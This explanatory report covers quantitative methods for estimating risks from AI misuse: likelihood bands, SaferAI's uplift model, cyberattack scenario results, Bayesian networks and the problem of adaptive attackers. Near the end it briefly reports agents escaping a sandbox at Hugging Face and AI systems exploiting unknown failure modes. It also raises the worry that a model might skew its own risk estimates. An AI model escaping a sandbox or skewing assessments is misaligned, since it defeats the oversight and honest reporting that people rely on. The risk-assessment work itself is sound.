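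## How far the chains can be given numbers

The figures in the retailer's event trees are invented, but a real retailer could get most of them from its own logs. Analysts have no such logs for rarer and larger harms, such as criminals using a language model to shut down a power station. They still want numbers so that they can compare them with a limit. Murray and colleagues note that American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours. AI developers have mostly set themselves qualitative limits, using phrases such as "meaningful uplift".

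In 2016, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew an early fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. Nobody had records from which to estimate the numbers for it. Newer methods deal with missing records by using wide ranges of values, asking experts about one step at a time, or modelling how the steps depend on each other.

### Bands of likelihood

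CARMA's assessors place each risk in a band of severity and a band of likelihood. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* argues that exact probabilities would be unjustified for events with little or no history, so its bands typically span a factor of ten. To find the likelihood of a harmful scenario, assessors multiply three probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

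Suppose the retailer wants to know how likely it is that a stalker uses its agent to find and hurt someone this year. The agent can look up addresses, so the first probability is 1. The assessor puts the chance of misuse in the band from 1 to 10 per cent, and uses the same band for the chance that misuse leads to injury. Multiplying the three gives a probability between 0.01 and 1 per cent. Each judgement filled one band, but the result covers two, 0.01 to 0.1 per cent and 0.1 to 1 per cent, and the assessor has to decide which is more likely.

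A wide band shows how little the assessor knows, but it is a poor guide to spending because a new identity check that halved the risk would often leave it in the same band. The formula also has no separate term for how many people attempt misuse, or how often. It doesn't fit harm without misuse, such as the hospital's wrong leaflet, unless the assessor changes the middle term.

### Four factors, with and without AI

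SaferAI's method does count attempts. For an attack, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors:

risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

They work in six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios.
2. Divide each one into factors, and the chance of success into the steps of the attack.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
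4. Choose measurements that indicate what a model can do, in practice mostly benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the yearly loss.

Uplift is the difference that AI makes, which they usually express as the risk with AI divided by the baseline. In this invented case, fraudsters claim that the retailer's parcels never arrived:

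| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 50 | 75 | 1.5 |
| Claims each per year | 20 | 60 | 3 |
| Chance that a claim succeeds | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Loss per success | £60 | £70 | 1.17 |
| Yearly loss | £6,000 | £47,250 | 7.9 |

The uplift is nearly eightfold, but a study that measured only how convincing the claims had become would find an uplift of 1.5.

The baseline is hard to estimate. SaferAI's team uses statistics from roughly two or three years earlier, when few attackers used AI, but crime also changes for reasons other than AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that estimating the baseline will get harder as more attackers use AI, because there will be fewer unaided attacks to measure. Researchers may then have to recruit volunteers and compare those who have AI help with those who don't.

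To connect a benchmark score to the real world, the team ranks a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picks about five. For each one, experts suppose it is the hardest task a model can solve more than nine times in ten. They estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to write working malware. The answers form a curve, so analysts can use a new model's score to look up its value without asking the experts again.

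The experts follow a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). They first estimate alone, then discuss their disagreements without having to resolve them, then estimate again. The organisers combine the second set of estimates. For each value, an expert gives the lowest plausible figure, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes first is meant to reduce overconfidence.

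The team then combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to build up a distribution of possible losses. Multiplying the best guesses would be quicker but misleading, because an average can be far from the most likely value. For quantities such as losses, the team uses a distribution whose average is:

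average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the loss from an attack is most likely £50,000 but could be anywhere from £10,000 to £1 million, the average is about £202,000, four times the most likely figure.

### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios and compares the baseline with attackers who had unrestricted use of the best AI of October 2025. The numbers in the second column run from 1 for amateurs to 5 for the most capable states.

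| Scenario | Attacker | Expected yearly loss with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fraudulent business emails | 1 | Up, more than in any other scenario |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Up |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | 2 | Up |
| Flooding a website with traffic | 3 | Up |
| Ransomware against a small company | 3 | Up |
| Ransomware against a large company | 3 | Down |
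| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | 4 | Up |
| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | 4 | Up |
| Espionage | 5 | Down |

When they assumed instead that the AI could solve every benchmark task, the estimated losses were even higher. In some of the nine scenarios, the largest cause of the increase was a greater number of attackers, and in others it was a higher chance of success. It was never the number of attempts per attacker. AI also didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

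The two falls look odd, since a state's hackers could choose not to use a tool that made them worse. Part of the explanation is that language models, rather than people, supplied these estimates. Their stated reasoning was that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average by itself. Suppose the baseline for yearly attacks is most likely 20, with a range from 10 to 200 and an average of 48. If the estimate with AI is most likely 25, with a range from 15 to 40, the average falls to 26 even though the most likely number has risen. The falls are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

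Human experts estimated the uplift in only one scenario, ransomware against a small company. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten factors and five difficulty levels for each benchmark, so each expert had to give up to 50 sets of estimates, which could take a month of part-time work. For the other scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts and had one human expert look for implausible answers.

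The team had estimates from both the model and human experts only for the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These quantities are multiplied together, so halving the attackers, attempts and losses would reduce the total to an eighth. The experts' estimate of total uplift was in places more than ten times the model's. The model's results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low, or the experts may have overestimated the uplift.

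The human experts also disagreed with each other. Their average estimate of total risk was above the middle half of the distribution because a small share of very high values pulled it up. They disagreed more about quantities as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every difficulty level.

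The team also simplified by assuming that attackers had got past all the model's safeguards and that defenders didn't use AI to improve their defences, which makes the estimates too high. But it asked experts about average losses, which probably leaves out some of the rare, enormous ones and makes the estimates too low. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the estimates more useful for comparing risks.

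### Whether the benchmarks still separate models

Everything in these nine models depends on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. In May 2024 GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of Cybench. By October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 to 60 per cent, while the best score on BountyBench was 12.5 per cent.

Cybench has probably stopped distinguishing between the best models since then. Models had already solved more than half of it a year before GPT-6 Astra, which can take over AISI's hardest simulated network. If the best models now score close to the maximum, SaferAI's rules would exclude Cybench and it would need replacing. BountyBench had much more room left, so it is harder to guess whether it still distinguishes between the best models.

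The curve ends at the score for solving every task in the benchmark, so all models that reach that score get the same risk estimate. To extend the curve, the team would have to choose harder tasks and ask the experts again.

A separate problem is that the benchmarks poorly match the crime being estimated. The largest uplift was for phishing, which depends on persuasion, but neither benchmark tests persuasion. The estimators had to infer how well a model writes a deceptive email from how well it solves hacking problems.

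### Modelling what the steps have in common

Jackson and colleagues describe a third method, which some of them proposed earlier in 2026. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain quantity to the things that influence it. Each quantity has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of those influences. The network, which also includes defences, is meant to estimate the chance that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a limit at which a government or company has promised to act.

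In the retailer's case, how good a fraudster's language model is might influence both the filter and the reviewer:

| Fraudster's model | Share of attempts | Filter misses | Reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Basic | 80% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Average | | 10% | 30% |

The averages match the figures in the retailer's original event tree. Multiplying them suggests that 3 per cent of manipulated requests get past both barriers. The network gives 6.75 per cent (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.175), so the estimate of wrongful payments rises from 0.3 a year to about 0.7.

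The network can also be used to update probabilities after an event. Before the filter runs, there is a 20 per cent chance that a request came from someone with an advanced model. If the filter misses the request, that chance rises to 80 per cent, and the retailer has good reason to send the request to its most careful reviewer.

These benefits require many more numbers. A yes-or-no quantity with three yes-or-no influences needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten influences needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of them. An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, so, like an event tree, it has trouble representing an agent that learns from its own wrongful refunds.

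This method differs from SaferAI's only in degree. Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates, and they ask for each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. They leave out many other connections to keep the calculation manageable. For example, more criminals will probably attempt an attack if it is more likely to work, but their network doesn't link the two.

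### Ten parameters and 45 pairs

A risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs of parameters (10 × 9 / 2), and any pair might be correlated. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that none are. They consider this assumption rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

Assuming that factors are independent can make a large difference even when every individual estimate is right. Suppose AI might double each of ten factors or leave it unchanged, with equal chances. If the factors are independent, the average increase in risk is about 58-fold (1.5¹⁰). If they all double together or not at all, the average is about 513-fold ((1 + 2¹⁰) / 2), and half the time there is no increase. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would understate both the average increase and the chance of no increase.

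SaferAI's team reduces the problem in two ways. Experts estimate each step for a model with a given benchmark score, so they can account for a more capable model helping with every step. The simulation also draws all the values in a run from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. Neither method accounts for an influence that all the experts overlooked.

Analysts could add a correlation for every pair, but this would mean estimating 45 more numbers, and the uncertainty in those estimates could outweigh the improvement. That is a reason to use fewer parameters, or to model only the few most important shared causes, as in the retailer's small network.

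### How finely to divide a chain

An expert may find it easier to judge whether a gang's phishing email would fool a hospital receptionist than to estimate how likely the gang is to break into the hospital's network. Smaller steps like this are also easier to match with a benchmark, and they help defenders see where an attack is most likely to fail.

An expert who estimates the chance of a whole break-in can allow for routes that nobody has written down. But if analysts calculate that chance from named routes, the total leaves out any others. Suppose the named routes are phishing, with a 10 per cent chance of working, and an unpatched server, with a 20 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 28 per cent. If an unnamed route, also independent, has a 5 per cent chance of working, the true figure is about 32 per cent. Analysts can add a "leak" term to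 account for unnamed routes, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity.

Dividing an attack into more steps can also lower its estimated chance of success, even though the attack hasn't changed. If an attack has five necessary steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, the attack succeeds 33 per cent of the time. If analysts split every step in two and experts still answer "80 per cent" for each half, the estimate drops to 11 per cent. Murray and colleagues try to avoid this by leaving out steps that aren't essential and steps that could fail only for a reason already counted.

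Experts may also picture different attacks. If one imagines a quiet break-in and another a noisy one, averaging their estimates for each step may produce numbers that don't fit any attack that could happen.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubts that dividing the risk into steps is worthwhile, and guesses that experts would do better if asked directly for the yearly risk. Researchers could test this on a common crime with good records by asking one group of experts to estimate the yearly total and another to estimate the steps, then comparing both sets of estimates with the records. The result might differ for attacks that nobody has seen, because experts would have no experience of the total to draw on.

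### Checking the numbers

SaferAI's team tested whether its expert reviewers would notice bad estimates. It gave one reviewer a baseline scenario with twelve probabilities and warned him that some might be false. The team had falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for them.

| Step of the attack | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
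| Gaining higher access rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting data to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

He objected to all three false values, and each time his view was closer to the original. This shows that he was paying attention and that his beliefs were roughly in line with the team's. It does little to show that the original figures were accurate, because he and the team could share a mistaken belief. The team had marked the evidence for these steps as weak. The paper includes only his comments on the false values, so it is also unclear how readily he would have objected to the genuine ones.

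Testing AI risk models against real events would be much better. Insurers can compare a flood model with decades of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. Even models of ordinary cybercrime are hard to test, because victims hide attacks, sources disagree widely about the damage, and incident records rarely note whether the attacker used AI.

Murray and colleagues suggest publishing predictions before running experiments that measure uplift, in which some volunteers attempt a task with AI and others without. Such an experiment can check one step of a chain. They also offer a real-world prediction from one of their models, which implies that when AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal data, enough for security companies to notice. If AI reached that point and the attacks didn't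 increase, something in the model would be wrong. An increase would be harder to interpret, because attackers' methods, defences and AI all change at once.

Analysts can also check whether a conclusion holds when the inputs change. For example, they can double a doubtful figure and study it further if the result changes a lot. If the result hardly changes, the figure's accuracy matters less. A model can pass this check and still be wrong, because the check varies only the figures already in the model and can't reveal a missing pathway to harm.

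### Attackers who choose after seeing the defence

An attacker, unlike a failing pipe, chooses a route after seeing the defences. The probability of each route therefore depends on what the defender does, and an analyst who treats it as fixed will misjudge how much a defence helps. Better data wouldn't solve this problem, and the objection is older than these methods. In 2008 the US National Research Council, a different body from the NRC that regulates reactors, criticised the use of event trees to estimate the risk of bioterrorism. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox has made the same objection.

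Suppose fraudsters try to defraud the retailer 1,000 times a year. In 700 attempts they claim that a parcel never arrived, which works 10 per cent of the time. In the other 300 they return an empty box, which works 8 per cent of the time. The retailer can afford one of two defences. Photographing each delivery would cut the success rate of false non-delivery claims to 1 per cent. Checking customers' refund histories would cut the success rate of both frauds to 5 per cent.

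| Successful frauds a year | Fraudsters keep their habits | Fraudsters switch to the best route |
|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 94 | 100 |
| Photographs | 31 | 80 |
| Refund-history check | 50 | 50 |

An event tree with fixed probabilities ranks the photographs above the refund-history check. But if the fraudsters all adapt by returning empty boxes, the photographs prevent few frauds and the refund-history check is the better choice. Ignoring this adaptation distorts the ranking of the defences as well as the estimated size of the risk. This is a particular problem for models whose makers recommend them mainly for ranking.

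More expert opinion wouldn't necessarily help. An expert could estimate exactly how often fraudsters have used each route and still be wrong about next year. Fraudsters may also know something the expert doesn't, such as a weakness in the warehouse. If the retailer's risk assessment leaked, they could even read it and choose a route it had ranked as unlikely.

One reply is that a probability in an event tree can express the analyst's uncertainty about what the attacker will do against a particular defence, rather than a fixed property of the attacker. The retailer would then estimate the share of each type of fraud separately for every defence it considers. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice somebody has to predict how fraudsters will respond to a defence they have never faced, and the number of estimates grows with each defence considered.

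Another reply is to model the attackers' choice by assuming that they take whichever route pays best. This gives the right-hand column of the table. It is a useful worst case, but real criminals have habits, limited skills and incomplete information, so many would go on making false delivery claims for a while. The number of frauds after the retailer introduces photographs would probably lie between 31 and 80, moving closer to 80 as word spread.

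Analysts can also limit how long they rely on an estimate. SaferAI's models cover the year ahead, and Murray and colleagues expect to keep updating, retiring and replacing them. Even a year may be too long because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, methods of attack and defence change from month to month, and the two sides react to each other even during a single attack. Analysts could include these reactions in their models, or simulate many attackers and defenders responding to each other, but both approaches need more parameters.

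The objection doesn't apply to every initiating event. Nothing steers a wrong answer from the retailer's agent toward the weakest barrier, so fixed failure rates suit it much better, at least until somebody changes the agent. But the objection also applies to some events without a human attacker. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* warns that an AI system may find and exploit failure modes that nobody knew about. The agents that broke into Hugging Face looked for a way out of their sandbox and used what they found, so past failures of the sandbox would have been a poor guide to the next one.

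### What 22 experts left unsettled

Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 on a workshop of experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The experts didn't agree on which kind of diagram suits which risk, or on how many scenarios are enough. Because every model leaves some scenarios out, many current results may be lower limits on the total risk. A lower limit can still help a company decide where to spend money first, but a regulator can't use it to conclude that a system is safe.

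There was more agreement that the field will need several models of the same risk. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, analysts can be more confident, and if they don't, the disagreement shows which assumptions matter. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order. But agreement is less reassuring when the models share an assumption. In the fraud example, ten models that all kept the fraudsters' choices fixed would agree on the photographs, but they would all be wrong if the fraudsters adapted.

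Participants were divided over using language models in place of human experts. The case for it is that few people know both AI and, say, biological weapons, and those who do are expensive to consult. One concern is circularity, because the system making the estimate is built in much the same way as the system under assessment. A very capable model might also recognise what its answer was for and skew it. Policymakers may also give less weight to a model's estimate than to a person's, even if the model forecasts just as well.

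The workshop set no schedule for updating a risk model. Like CARMA, participants generally preferred to update in response to events, not only on a schedule. That requires someone to record the assumption behind each number and watch for evidence against it, and participants worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up.

The participants also didn't settle who should do the work. Some wanted AI developers to build the basic models and outside evaluators to challenge them with independent information. An organisation that helps a developer build its model shouldn't later audit it. Developers may be reluctant to describe a dangerous scenario before they have a remedy, because they could face lawsuits. Participants therefore suggested legal protection for those who report in good faith. Evaluators would need the full details to check the numbers, but publishing those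 details could show an attacker which route nobody is watching.
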